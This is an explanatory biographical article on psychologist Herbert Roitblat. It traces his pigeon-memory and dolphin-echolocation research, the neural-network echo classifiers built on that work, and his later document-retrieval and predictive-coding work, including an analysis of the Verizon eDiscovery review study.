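# The career of Herbert Roitblat, from dolphin echolocation to data science and general AI

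## Who is Herbert Roitblat, and what did he study first?

Herbert L. Roitblat is an American psychologist and data scientist. He studied memory and perception in animals, became a professor at the University of Hawaii, and built computer models of how dolphins recognize objects by sound. He later worked at DolphinSearch, OrcaTec and Mimecast on software that sorts and retrieves legal documents. He has argued in his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2021) and in later papers that current methods in artificial intelligence cannot produce general intelligence, by which he means the ability to handle the full range of problems that people handle.

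### Outline of his career

Roitblat's main paper on pigeon memory, "Codes and coding processes in pigeon short-term memory," came out in 1980. A theoretical article, "The meaning of representation in animal memory," followed in 1982. He edited the collection *Animal Cognition* with Thomas Bever and Herbert Terrace in 1984, and published a textbook, *Introduction to Comparative Cognition*, in 1987. His interest in how words relate to meanings dates from the same decade. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (2024), he recalls noticing in the second half of the 1980s that his dictionary gave 82 definitions of the word "strike."

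Patents give rough dates for Roitblat's time at OrcaTec and Mimecast. Trea's *Herbert Lawrence Roitblat*, a profile in a patent database, lists two patents with OrcaTec, issued in September 2012 and March 2013, and one with Mimecast, issued in June 2024. Patents often issue years after the work is done, so these dates do not show when he joined or left either company. The 2024 essay and a February 2025 paper, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, name Roitblat as the sole author and list no institution.

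### Comparative cognition and the dispute over representations

Comparative cognition is the study of how different animal species perceive, remember and decide. When Roitblat entered the field, psychologists were still arguing over whether anything animals do should be called cognition. The argument was about representations, meaning anything an animal, person or machine holds internally that stands for something in the world.

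From the early 1900s to the late 1960s, most learning theorists did without internal representations. Grant and Kelly, in *Anticipation and Short-Term Retention in Pigeons*, begin their history of the subject with Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect of 1898. Thorndike held that the connection between an action and the stimuli present at the time grows stronger when the action turns out well and weaker when it turns out badly. On this view, a rat that has mastered a maze has acquired a string of habits, each triggered by the sights and smells at one corner, and has no internal representation of the maze or the food at the end of it.

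Edward Tolman disagreed, because he thought that rats form a "cognitive map" of a maze and expect food at a particular place in it. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik reported that rats learned the layout of a complex maze even when the goal box was empty. The Law of Effect didn't explain why the correct turns would grow stronger, since no reward had followed any of them. Clark Hull, Kenneth Spence and others responded by adding new mechanisms to the stimulus-response account, and most psychologists continued to support that account.

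Later experiments made that position much harder to hold. In studies that began in the 1970s, researchers taught rats that a tone signaled sugar. They then made the sugar less appealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness, and sounded the tone again without sugar. The rats now showed little of their earlier excitement. If they had only formed a habit of getting excited at the tone, the change in the sugar's appeal should not have affected their reaction, so they had evidently learned what the tone predicted. Lever-pressing experiments in the 1980s gave the same result for animals' own actions, and Grant and Kelly consider this evidence decisive.

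Roitblat has since explained the issue using two terms from a 1948 paper by Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl. An *intervening variable* only summarizes observations. Electrical resistance, for example, is the ratio of voltage to current, so it cannot explain the voltage drop that defines it. A *hypothetical construct*, such as the electron, is a thing or process that nobody has yet observed but that may exist. A follower of B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist of the 1950s and 1960s, might report that a pigeon has formed an association between a lighted button and food. Roitblat considers that only a description of the pecking. A claim that the pigeon *expects* food proposes something inside the bird, and it can be wrong.

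As recently as 2017, Gallistel wrote in *Learning and Representation* that associative theories still dominate thinking in neurobiology. He contrasted them with theories in which the brain computes a representation of the experienced world.

### Matching-to-sample

Roitblat's pigeon work took a narrower question. Suppose that a pigeon does hold something in memory for a few seconds. What is it?

The standard tool was matching-to-sample, a test in which a subject is given one item, the sample, and must then pick its match from several others. Usually a pigeon faces three keys in a row. The center key lights up with the sample color, such as red. The two outer keys then light up, one red and one green, and the pigeon gets food only if it pecks the red one. On other trials the sample is green, and the pigeon must peck green. The sample varies at random and the choices swap sides, so always pecking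 red or always pecking left gives a bird no advantage. Grant and Kelly report that after 10 to 15 sessions of 48 trials, most pigeons choose correctly at least 95% of the time.

To turn this into a memory test, the experimenter switches the sample off and waits a few seconds before lighting the choices, so the bird has to remember something during the delay. It could remember the sample ("red") and apply the rule when the choices appear, which researchers call a retrospective code. Or it could apply the rule at once and remember which key it is going to peck, which they call a prospective code. In the 1980 paper, Roitblat described the second possibility as translating the sample into "a form isomorphic with the correct test stimulus," meaning one with the same structure as the right answer.

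When the sample and answer are both red, the two codes are the same, so no result can distinguish them. Roitblat therefore used a symbolic version of the task, in which the experimenter pairs each sample with an answer that looks nothing like it, for example a color with a tilted line.

### What the pigeons' errors showed

The idea for the experiment came from work on people. In 1964 R. Conrad showed his subjects written consonants and examined their mistakes in recalling them. They confused letters that sound alike, such as B and V, more often than letters that look alike, such as B and R. Conrad concluded that they had stored the letters as sounds, although they had only seen them. The general rule is that the more alike two representations are, the more often one is mistaken for the other. Roitblat later recommended using this rule to study machines as well.

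Roitblat trained three pigeons. Two were shown a color as the sample (orange, red or blue) and chose among three lines: vertical, 12 degrees off vertical, and horizontal. The third was shown a line and chose among the colors. *Retrospective vs. Prospective Processes In Delayed Matching-to-Sample* (Stonebraker, 1981), a doctoral dissertation that built on the experiment, gives the angles. The correct lines for orange and red, which look alike, were far apart, while those for orange and blue, which look different, were only 12 degrees apart. A bird remembering the sample should therefore make different mistakes from one remembering the choice it was about to make.

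| Sample | Correct choice | Likely mistake if the bird remembers the sample | Likely mistake if the bird remembers its coming choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 12° line | Horizontal line (orange confused with red) | Vertical line |
| Red | Horizontal line | 12° line (red confused with orange) | None in particular |
| Blue | Vertical line | None in particular | 12° line |

The delay between sample and choices ranged from 0.25 to 5.6 seconds. A bird might peck a vertical line instead of a slightly tilted one simply because the two choices look alike, whatever it remembers of the sample. Such mistakes should be about as common after a short delay as after a long one, so confusions that become more common with longer delays are better evidence of what the bird remembered.

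Confusions between similar choices increased faster with the delay than confusions between similar samples, as expected if the birds remembered what they were about to do. However, the difference was statistically significant only in the two birds with color samples. This weakens the result more than two out of three suggests, because similar lines may just be harder for a pigeon to tell apart than similar colors. The third bird, which had line samples and color choices, was the check on that possibility, but its data were inconclusive. Grant and Kelly call the experiment perhaps the most powerful evidence for prospective codes from standard matching tasks, and also say they would welcome a replication.

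Roitblat and a colleague, Scopatz, followed it up in 1983 by giving three pigeons an ordinary matching task with red, green and blue to see how each trial affected the next. A bird's choice on the previous trial influenced its behavior, but the sample it had seen on that trial did not. Roitblat and Scopatz took this as further evidence that pigeons remember what to do. Grant and Kelly are unconvinced, because pecking a green key could itself leave a fresh memory of green, which would interfere on the next trial even if the bird was only trying to remember samples.

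Other laboratories reached conflicting conclusions. Peter Urcuioli and Thomas Zentall reasoned in 1986 that things that are easy to tell apart should last longer in memory. They found that accuracy fell more slowly with delay when the samples were colors than when they were lines. The type of choice had little effect on forgetting, and they concluded that pigeons remember samples. Roitblat replied in 1993 that a bird has to identify the sample before it can work out its choice, so a sample that is hard to make out would hurt performance under either kind of memory. Another problem was that birds with color samples scored about 96 to 98% when there was no delay, so close to perfect that the test could have hidden a real difference at the start and produced a false one later.

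Stonebraker tested the question without relying on errors of confusion. His eight pigeons saw a red or green sample, then chose between colors on some trials and between lines on others. A cue shown with the sample indicated which kind of choice would follow, but occasionally the cue was false. A bird that remembered only the sample color should have been just as accurate on those trials, but accuracy dropped. In a later experiment he made the cues uninformative, and the results indicated that pigeons can also remember the sample when they cannot prepare for the choice.

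The evidence that Grant and Kelly rate highest comes from a 1990 experiment with a different sort of task. Zentall and two colleagues lit five keys and rewarded a pigeon for pecking each of them once. A pause caused more errors after two or three pecks than after one or four. A bird that remembers only the keys it has pecked should do worse the later the pause comes. The rise and fall in errors makes sense if the bird starts by remembering the keys it has pecked and, when that list gets long, switches to remembering the ones still left. So pigeons can remember what they have yet to do, as Roitblat proposed in 1980, though his own experiment used only three birds, too few to establish it.

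### "The meaning of representation in animal memory"

Roitblat's 1982 article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long paper together with short responses from other researchers and a reply from the author. The article drew more than twenty responses, including "Misrepresenting behaviorism" and "Representation: A concept that fills no gaps."

Roitblat wanted to define what a representation is before anyone debated which animals have which kinds. He held that animal memory contains representations of events in the environment and of the animal's own behavior, and he defined general terms for describing them. For instance, it can be practical to describe a memory image in picture-like terms, even though it is not a picture in the head. He also thought it convenient to set aside how a brain physically stores representations.

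Juan Delius, a psychologist in Bochum, accepted the main point. In his 1982 commentary, *Memory*, he called it an "incontrovertible fact" that a pigeon's brain, with millions of neurons and thousands of connections each, represents events. But he objected to leaving the brain out, asking, "Convenient to whom?" He pointed out that a map and a list are easy to tell apart as words, but that the difference might disappear in a network of associations. He also doubted that any tidy general theory would fit animal memory, because evolution had put it together by accident and selection.

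Delius also thought that Roitblat had given too little weight to retrieval, since a memory test may show only the minimum that an animal remembers. He suggested that a rat collecting food in a maze might reveal other memories if a terrier chased it. Similarly, the pigeons' errors are evidence about the memory they used to choose a key, but a bird relying on a memory of its coming choice may still have remembered the color it had seen.

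Roitblat answered his critics in a single paper, "Representations and cognition," which the philosophy index PhilArchive lists at pages 394 to 406 of the same issue. He has continued to distinguish what a representation does from what it is made of. In his 2024 essay, he gives an account of understanding without taking a position on whether a biological brain is relevant.

His 1987 textbook, *Introduction to Comparative Cognition*, introduced students to the wider field, in which pigeon memory is one topic among many.

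### How a neural network learns

Roitblat used neural networks in his work on dolphins. A neural network is a program made up of connected units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes a new number on. People train the network on examples whose answers they already know, such as echoes from known objects. For each example, the network produces an answer, and a training procedure measures the error and changes every connection strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In the method called backpropagation, the size of each change depends on how much that connection contributed to the error. Before researchers found this method, they could train networks with a single layer but did not know how to train networks with several, which can solve harder problems. The errors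 shrink over many rounds, but the real test is whether the network also gets new examples right. People choose the examples, the layers, the pattern of connections and the goal, and Roitblat stresses that the machine itself only adjusts the strengths.

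## How did he study the way dolphins recognize objects by sound?

In Hawaii, Roitblat gave the matching test to dolphins, which had to compare objects by their echoes. An echolocating dolphin clicks each time it collects information, so researchers can follow how it reaches its decision, whereas a pigeon shows only the decision itself, by its final peck.

### How echolocation works

Echolocation, or biosonar, means finding and identifying objects by emitting sounds and listening to the echoes. A bottlenose dolphin produces clicks inside its head and sends them out through its forehead in a beam about 10 degrees wide. Each click lasts 40 to 70 millionths of a second, according to Harley and DeLong's *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin* (2008). The clicks are broadband, meaning that each contains a wide range of frequencies, with the strongest somewhere between 40 and 130 kHz.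 Dolphins can hear up to about 150 kHz, compared with about 20 kHz for people.

After making a click, a dolphin usually waits for the echo and then another 19 to 45 thousandths of a second, presumably to process what it heard, before clicking again. Sound travels about 1,500 meters a second in seawater, so a dolphin 5 meters from an object can make roughly 20 to 40 clicks a second.

Sound reflects wherever it passes between materials that carry it differently, so a hollow tube returns one echo from the outside of its wall and another from the inside. The two often arrive less than 264 millionths of a second apart, too close for a dolphin to hear them as separate sounds. They overlap, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, and the dolphin may hear the result as a pitch. A slightly thicker wall changes the time between the echoes and therefore the pitch.

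An object's size, shape and material all affect its echo at once, so it is hard to identify the object from the echo. Turning an object can change its echo more than replacing it with a different one. A dolphin that keeps clicking gets a series of echoes, and Roitblat wanted to know whether it combines them.

### The Navy laboratory

The work took place at a Marine Corps air station in Kaneohe Bay, at what *Heptuna's Contributions to Biosonar* (Moore and Popper, 2019) describes as a major US Navy dolphin research facility. Whitlow Au, an electrical engineer who had earlier studied radar signals for the Air Force, headed its biosonar branch. An obituary from the Hawaii Institute of Marine Biology calls his 1974 paper on dolphin clicks seminal. He moved to the University of Hawaii when Congress closed the Navy's Hawaii laboratory in 1993. Patrick Moore spent 42 years in federal service and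 received Navy awards for work that included neural-network models (Moore and Popper, 2019). Paul Nachtigall and two colleagues had already presented a matching test with an echolocating dolphin in 1985.

The Navy wanted a sonar that could recognize objects as well as a dolphin can. In *Natural Dolphin Echo Recognition Using an Integrator Gateway Network* (1991), Roitblat, Moore and colleagues call this approach biomimetics, which means using animal studies to design artificial systems. Roitblat was the university psychologist on the team. The paper traces its theory of how the dolphin decides partly to his 1984 chapter on pigeon memory.

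### Rake's clicks

Roitblat, Ralph Penner and Nachtigall published the main experiment in 1990 as "Matching-to-sample by an echolocating dolphin." Rake, a blindfolded adult male dolphin, did an ordinary matching test with a short delay. He could click at the sample for as long as he liked, and he then chose among three objects by touching a wand in front of one. The objects were a plastic tube, a water-filled steel sphere and a solid aluminum cone.

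Rake chose correctly on 94.5% of trials, compared with 33% expected from guessing. He used an average of 37.2 clicks to examine the sample. He then scanned the three choices, where a scan was an unbroken run of clicks at one object. He averaged 4.2 scans, so he must sometimes have scanned an object more than once. He clicked most at the sphere, the object he was most likely to get wrong.

The sphere was 5 cm across and less than 5 meters away. In an earlier experiment, dolphins could detect a similar sphere, 7.6 cm across, from up to 113 meters away. Recognizing an object evidently takes much more information than detecting one.

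Roitblat and his colleagues explained Rake's clicking with sequential sampling theory, in which the dolphin adds the evidence from each new echo to the evidence from earlier ones and stops clicking when one answer has enough support. One echo might favor the sphere only slightly over the cone, but ten such echoes together favor it strongly. An animal that requires more support before it stops will use more clicks and make fewer mistakes. An object with less distinctive echoes should also take more clicks, as the sphere did.

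A simulation based on this theory reproduced Rake's scanning reasonably well, although the real dolphin was more variable. However, Rake could have produced a similar pattern without combining echoes, by ignoring unclear ones and clicking until he got a single good one. That would also take longer for a difficult object. The team used neural networks to compare the two possibilities.

### The echo-recognition networks

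The first network, from 1989, was a counterpropagation network that classified single echoes. In this type of network, the output layer assigns a label according to which unit in the middle layer responds most strongly to the input. The input was an echo's spectrum, meaning its strength at different frequencies. The researchers trained the network to assign each spectrum to one of the three objects, and it got more than 95% right. *Comparison of Sonar Discrimination by an Echolocating Dolphin* (Au, 1992) gives separate scores of 100% for echoes collected in a test pool and 97% for selected echoes of the dolphin's own clicks.

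The network needed only one echo for a task on which the dolphin used dozens. The team later found that the dolphin's clicks varied more than those in their first sample, so the echoes they had selected may have made the problem look easier than it was.

For the 1991 network, the team built the gathering of evidence into the design. Each echo entered as 30 numbers, one for its strength in each of 30 narrow frequency bands. The network kept a running total for every band. After *n* echoes, the total for one band was

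(x₁ − m₁) + (x₂ − m₂) + … + (xₙ − mₙ),

where *x* is an echo's strength in that band and *m* is the same echo's average strength across all 30 bands. Subtracting the average kept the totals manageable without losing the differences between bands. An extra input marked the first echo of each scan and reset the totals to zero, so echoes from one object did not mix with echoes from the next. Two more layers turned the totals into a score for each object. The researchers fixed the connections that did the adding and resetting, and training changed only those leading into the last two layers.

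Adding echoes together helps because the noise varies from one echo to the next, while the pattern produced by the object recurs. Noise might raise a band in one echo and lower it in the next. If the noise in each echo is independent, adding 16 echoes makes the pattern 16 times as strong but the noise only 4 times as strong.

The team trained the network on 60 echoes, with equal numbers from the cone, tube and sphere. They tested it on 30 of the dolphin's scans, which contained 1,335 echoes. The network processed each scan echo by echo until one object had 96% of the total output, and that object was its answer. If the scan ended first, its answer was the object with the highest output. The network identified the object correctly in 27 of the 30 scans, or 90%.

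The researchers then trained a standard network on the same data. It had the same number of units and adjustable connections, but it classified each echo separately and produced an answer when a single echo was clear enough. It identified 19 scans correctly, or about 63%. The network that added echoes together used an average of 11.67 echoes and the standard one used 11.57, so combining echoes made the answers more accurate but no faster. If the two designs were equally good, chance would produce a gap in accuracy this large less than 2% of the time. However, the test used only three objects and one dolphin, and it included the training echoes, which could have raised both scores. Au reports 90 to 93% accuracy for the version that Moore, Roitblat and their colleagues published in the journal *Neural Networks*.

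Au also tried a network on a harder problem. From 8 meters away, a dolphin had to tell a standard hollow cylinder from others whose walls were 0.2 to 0.8 mm thicker or thinner. Its accuracy ranged from 96% down to 52%, and guessing would have given 50%. Au trained the network on 20 echoes from each cylinder and tested it on 30 more. It outperformed the dolphin on most of the cylinders, but only when Au split the echoes into narrower frequency bands than he thought the dolphin's hearing could separate. He also pointed out that the network had an easier task. It received isolated recordings of the right echoes, while the dolphin had to find the cylinders, ignore other sounds and remember what it had heard.

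Roitblat extended this work with Au, Nachtigall and two Danish researchers. In a conference abstract, *Neural network modeling of a dolphin's sonar discrimination capabilities*, Andersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (1994) report measuring the energy in each frequency band over short slices of time. They gave these measurements to two networks, and the one trained by backpropagation did better than the counterpropagation network. Using timing and frequency together worked better than using either alone. In the full study, which followed in 1995, the improvement came from timing within an echo, whereas the 1991 network had gained from adding successive echoes together.

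Roitblat's later models included more of the dolphin's biology. In 1996 he worked with Au and Nachtigall on a model of dolphin hearing that began with 49 frequency filters, then aligned and combined the responses to several echoes. A year later, Roitblat, Hicks and others developed a sonar that sent dolphin-like clicks from a vehicle crawling along the seabed. It used neural networks to classify objects on or under the bottom.

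### Whether dolphins work like the networks

When a network matches a dolphin's accuracy, the echoes must contain enough information for the task, but the dolphin may use that information differently. In the 1991 test, the network reached its answers after about 12 echoes on average, while the dolphin's scans averaged 44.5 echoes.

People can also do the task, although their hearing is very different. DeLong, Au and Stamper (2007) played echoes from the cylinders to human listeners, slowed by a factor of 167 to bring them into the range of human hearing. The listeners scored 97.1%, compared with 82.3% for the dolphin. *The ability to recognize objects from bottlenose dolphin (Tursiops truncatus) echoes* (DeLong, Heberle and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in which both people and neural networks could recognize objects from echoes at unfamiliar angles.

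A dolphin's mistakes are more informative than its scores about how it recognizes objects, as was true of Roitblat's pigeons. Roitblat took part in two studies of these mistakes. DeLong, Au and colleagues (2006) compared a dolphin's errors with measurements of the echoes, and found that neither a single feature nor a simple weighted sum of features explained its choices. *Human Listeners Provide Insights Into Echo Features Used by Dolphins* (DeLong, Au and colleagues, 2007) compared the dolphin's errors with those of human listeners, since a dolphin and a person who confuse the same objects may be relying on the same features of the echoes. The dolphin appeared to use changes in the echoes as the object turned, which can't be detected from a single echo, rather than the echoes' overall loudness.

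The most direct evidence that dolphins combine echoes comes from *Multiecho processing by an echolocating dolphin* (2003), by Altes, Dankiewicz and colleagues, including Moore. They played computer-generated echoes in noise whenever a 17-year-old female dolphin clicked, so they could limit how many she heard. She could detect fainter echoes when more were available, up to 16. Her results closely fitted a model that reduces each echo to a yes or no and then counts the yeses, which is simpler than the running totals in the 1991 network. However, she only had to detect a target, and a dolphin identifying an object may need to keep more information from each echo.

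### Whether dolphins hear shapes

A dolphin could pass Rake's test by remembering a sound and choosing the object that produces the same sound, without knowing anything about the object itself. In 2003 Heidi Harley, Roitblat and a colleague ruled this out for another dolphin, Toby, by having him match objects between echolocation and sight. Toby examined an unfamiliar piece of junk with one sense, then chose among three objects using the other.

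To check whether Toby was just learning which sound went with which sight, the researchers rewarded him in some sets for choosing a particular object that didn't match. After examining a corkscrew, for example, he got a fish only if he chose a pumpkin. If he had just been learning pairs, these should have been as easy as true matches. But he chose the identical object on 498 of 672 trials, or 74%, and the rewarded one on only 90. He must have recognized something about the objects through both senses.

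Researchers disagree about what a dolphin perceives through echolocation. Louis Herman and Adam Pack, who ran similar tests with a dolphin called Elele, concluded that echolocation lets a dolphin perceive an object's shape directly. Harley and DeLong thought there was little evidence for picture-like perception. Echoes arrive one after another, whereas light from a whole scene reaches the eye at once. A dolphin might match objects by a few distinctive parts, or combine what it hears with what it has seen before.

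In *Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation*, Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2021) kept the shapes of the objects the same and changed the material. A dolphin named Ginsan examined each object by echolocation and chose its match by sight. The researchers then simulated how a click would reflect from each material.

| Material | Correct choices | Energy of simulated echo |
|---|---|---|
| Air-filled plastic pipes | 92.7% | 170.0 dB |
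| Pipes wrapped in soft foam | 88.5% | 170.0 dB |
| Water-filled plastic pipes | 62.5% | 144.6 dB |
| Rows of foam balls | 58.3% | 164.6 dB |

Ginsan had two choices in the tests with water-filled pipes and foam balls, so he would have been right about 50% of the time by guessing. His score with the foam balls was not reliably better than that. In the simulation, most of the click passed straight through the water-filled pipe, and its echo had about 1/350 the energy of the air-filled pipe's echo. The foam balls scattered sound in many directions. These results count against the idea that dolphins can perceive an object's shape whatever it is made of. They do not rule out shape perception when echoes are clear, just as people can see shapes but fail to in poor light. The simulation followed a single click in two dimensions, so it could not test what a dolphin gains from many clicks at different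 angles.

In *A dolphin-inspired compact sonar for underwater acoustic imaging*, Vishnu, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2022) tried to reconstruct shapes from the echoes of Ginsan's clicks. Ginsan had chosen correctly on all six trials in which the sample was either a square or a shape like a double F. Standard sonar processing produced blurry images that barely favored the right shape over the wrong one. The images became much clearer when the researchers added the assumption that an object fills only a small part of the space. They got similar results with an artificial sonar that sent dolphin-like clicks from three transmitters. The echoes therefore contain information about shape, but the researchers needed an extra assumption to extract it, and nobody knows whether dolphins make a similar one. The researchers also recorded echoes over a wider area than the dolphin could, using 16 underwater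 microphones spread across about twice the width of a dolphin's head.

Wild dolphins mostly need to recognize things like fish, not steel spheres. In *How Can Dolphins Recognize Fish According to Their Echoes*, Yovel and Au (2010) collected echoes from real fish at many angles and found that they could tell the species apart using statistical methods.

Engineers still train neural networks to recognize objects from echoes. The Debrief, a news site, describes a project that trained networks on simulated echoes from cubes, spheres and cylinders because real recordings are slow and expensive to collect. Other researchers apply neural networks to the sounds that whales and dolphins make. The thesis *Detection and Classification of Cetacean Echolocation Clicks using Image-based Object Detection Methods* (2026) deals with finding and classifying their clicks, using examples that biologists labeled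 by hand.

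## How did he come to build software for lawyers, and how well did such software work?

Roitblat's interest in ambiguous words led him from dolphin research to work on documents. In an interview with IT World Canada, a technology news site, he again used the word "strike" as an example. People can strike a pose, strike a match or strike out for Chicago, and an idea can strike them. A listener settles on the right meaning within about a fifth of a second and doesn't notice the others. Search engines of the time couldn't do this, so they returned documents about every kind of strike.

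### DolphinSearch

Roitblat thought that a neural network could work out the meaning of a word like "strike" from its context. His dolphin networks had learned to recognize objects from the mix of frequencies in an echo, and the words around "strike" form a comparable pattern. The word probably refers to baseball if "pitcher" and "inning" appear nearby, and to a labor dispute if "union" and "wages" do.

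He became chief science officer of DolphinSearch, a company in Ojai, California, that built a search engine on this idea. The company trained a network on documents that a particular group already considered relevant. The network learned which words the group used together, and so what its members usually meant by them. The search engine then looked for the word the user typed and related words, and ranked the results by relevance. Trea lists Roitblat as the inventor on DolphinSearch's patent for retrieving documents by context, issued in February 2001.

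Lawyers had a particular need for this kind of search. In a US lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other. Finding and handing over the electronic ones is called eDiscovery, and a document that falls within the request is called responsive. Guessing which words those documents contain is hard. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) recounts a 1985 study of a case about a San Francisco commuter train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The attorneys thought their searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but the real figure was about 20%. The victims' side had written about an "accident" or a "disaster," while the railway's side had written about "the unfortunate incident."

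By 2002 DolphinSearch was selling to law firms in partnership with the legal publisher LexisNexis. In *LexisNexis Litigation Support by DolphinSearch*, Osinoff and Frances, who both worked for DolphinSearch, describe a training session at the firm Carlton Fields in which someone searched for a Senate bill. The results included documents that never mentioned the bill but named the legislator who had proposed it. The firm said the software saved one client more than $125,000 and cut document sorting from seven months to two. Osinoff and Frances give no figures for accuracy.

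Andy Kraftsow, the company's president, told IT World Canada that the software understood a text in a way nearly "indistinguishable from the way a human recognizes" information. Henry Lieberman, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, considered the product sound and thought it "seemed to do better, on average" than others, but he "wouldn't say it's earth-shattering." He also expected competition from latent semantic indexing, another statistical method of finding related words. The Senate bill example fits Lieberman's view better, because the software only needed to detect that the legislator's name and the subject of the bill often occurred together to find those documents.

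DolphinSearch reported on its 2005 home page, *Setting the Standard for Accuracy In Electronic Document Discovery*, that it was processing more than 50 terabytes of data a year. Daticon, another company in the field, later bought it, according to a CT Ventures profile.

### OrcaTec and predictive coding

By 2011 Roitblat was chief technology officer and chief scientist of OrcaTec. Two of the company's three patents, the first from August 2011, cover a way of grouping related items. The third covers retrieving documents with "language models." He had applied for it by 2008, when the term usually meant a table of how likely words are to occur together. His patent with Mimecast, an email security company, deals with attacks, countermeasures and archiving. Mimecast had applied for it by June 2022.

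OrcaTec's main business was predictive coding, which means training software on documents that people have labeled so that it can label the rest. A simple version works much like an email spam filter, treating each word as evidence. Suppose one document in ten is responsive, so the odds are 1 to 9, and the word "rebate" is five times as common in responsive documents as in others. A document containing "rebate" then has odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%. If it also contains a second word, independent of the first and also five times as common in responsive documents, the odds rise to 25 to 9, or about 74%.

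In *Optimal document decisioning* (2011) and other posts on OrcaTec's blog, Roitblat traced the method to a 1961 paper by M. E. Maron, who also worked on the train study. When a competitor, Recommind, announced in June 2011 that it had patented predictive coding, he replied that the patent covered only one narrow combination of techniques. He also recalled trying and failing to interest lawyers in the idea in 2002 and 2003.

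With OrcaTec's software, an expert labeled a random sample of documents while the program learned to predict the labels. The program then picked out the documents in the whole collection that were probably responsive. Roitblat advised lawyers to have trusted people read those before handing any over. He estimated that predictive coding cost a few cents per document, compared with a dollar or more for a human reader. But lawyers wanted to know whether it was as accurate as a human reader.

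### The Verizon study

Roitblat had already tried to answer this with two lawyers, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot. Their paper appeared online in 2009 and in print in January 2010. It used documents from the Justice Department's investigation of Verizon's purchase of MCI, another telecommunications company. Verizon had collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees. After removing duplicates, it had 225 attorneys review the remaining 1.6 million. They worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document. Verizon gave the Justice Department 176,440 documents, so it paid about $77 for each one.

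Nobody knew which documents were responsive, so the researchers compared the decisions of new reviewers and software with those of the original attorneys. They reasoned that if human review is an acceptable standard, software that agrees with the original review as often as a second human team does should be acceptable too. About two years after the original review, two teams of five experienced reviewers each read the same random sample of 5,000 documents. Two eDiscovery companies also ran their software, called System C and System D, on 1.8 million documents.

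Team A agreed with the original review on 75.6% of the sample and Team B on 72.0%. The teams agreed with each other on only 70.3%. System C agreed with the original review on 83.2% of its documents and System D on 83.6%.

However, these percentages are a poor measure of quality. The original attorneys had marked only 488 of the 5,000 sampled documents as responsive. Someone who labeled every document nonresponsive without reading it would have agreed with them on the other 4,512, or 90.2%, which is a higher rate than either team or either system achieved.

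Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are responsive, and recall is the share of responsive documents that are retrieved. Lawyers usually worry more about recall, because a court may punish a party that fails to hand over what it should. But both measures depend on how readily a reviewer marks documents as responsive. A reviewer who marks every document as responsive has perfect recall but very low precision.

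### Why a psychologist would use d′

Roitblat and his colleagues therefore also used d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory. Engineers developed the theory during the Second World War to measure how well radar could detect objects, and psychologists later applied it to human judgment. Roitblat explained it with a hearing test in which a person says whether a faint tone was present. If she earns a dollar for each tone she hears and loses only 50 cents for each mistake, she will say yes more often, although her hearing is no better. The theory separates her sensitivity (how well she can tell a tone from silence) from her bias (how readily she says yes).

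For document review, the formula is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate).

The false-alarm rate is the share of nonresponsive documents that the reviewer wrongly marks as responsive. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Team A had a recall of 48.8%, which becomes −0.03, and a false-alarm rate of 21.5%, which becomes −0.79. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d′ of 0.76. A reviewer who marks responsive and nonresponsive documents as responsive at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

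Most of the paper's d′ scores appear only on a graph, but they can be calculated from its counts. The last row of counts is mislabeled "System C" and belongs to System D. The adjudicated decisions in the table below are the two teams' decisions after Oot, a senior Verizon litigator, settled the 1,487 cases in which the teams disagreed.

| Compared with the original review | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
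|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 19.7% | 48.8% | 21.5% | 0.76 |
| Team B | 18.3% | 53.9% | 26.0% | 0.74 |
| Adjudicated decisions | 22.6% | 44.3% | 16.4% | 0.84 |
| System C | 27.1% | 45.8% | 12.9% | 1.03 |
| System D | 29.5% | 52.7% | 13.2% | 1.19 |

Team B marked more documents as responsive than Team A, but its d′ was about the same. Team B was more willing to say yes, but no better at telling the documents apart. System D found nearly as many of the responsive documents as Team B, with half the false-alarm rate. A reviewer with no bias toward yes or no would classify about 65% of each kind of document correctly with a d′ of 0.76, and about 72% with a d′ of 1.19. The software did better than the teams, but neither did very well. Even System D missed nearly half of the documents that the original attorneys had marked as responsive.

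### How much the study proves

The original review was unreliable. Few of the 225 attorneys knew much about the business or the legal strategy before they started, and many must have been exhausted. When a later reviewer disagreed with them, the reviewer may have been right. The researchers acknowledged this and said they did not know which documents were truly relevant.

The systems also had human help. OrcaTec's *Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010) explains that one learned partly from the adjudicated decisions. The other used the Justice Department's request, the reviewers' training materials and the company's own map of related concepts. The first system therefore benefited from two teams' reading and a senior litigator's judgment, while each team worked alone. This help can't fully explain the result, because both systems matched the original review better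 than the adjudicated decisions did. Roitblat and his colleagues suggested that software does well partly because it is consistent. A tired person may label the same document differently on different days, which lowers agreement with any standard.

The authors also had interests in the outcome. Roitblat worked for a company that sold eDiscovery software, Kershaw ran a law and consulting firm, and Oot, who settled the teams' disagreements, worked for Verizon. The authors stated that they had no financial relationship with the companies that supplied the systems or the reviewers, and that these companies had donated their work. The study covers only one case and two systems, both from companies that volunteered. It is good evidence that software could match a second human review of the Verizon documents, but weaker evidence about predictive coding in general.

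Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, showed how much the two teams' scores depended on which decisions were counted as correct. When they rescored the teams, counting the adjudicated decisions as correct, Team A's recall rose from 48.8% to 77.1% and its precision from 19.7% to 60.9%. This standard favors the teams, because it counts them as right whenever they agreed with each other. But the change was much larger than the gap between the teams and the software, so Grossman and Cormack called the comparison inconclusive. They couldn't rescore the software in the same way, because one system had been trained on the adjudicated decisions.

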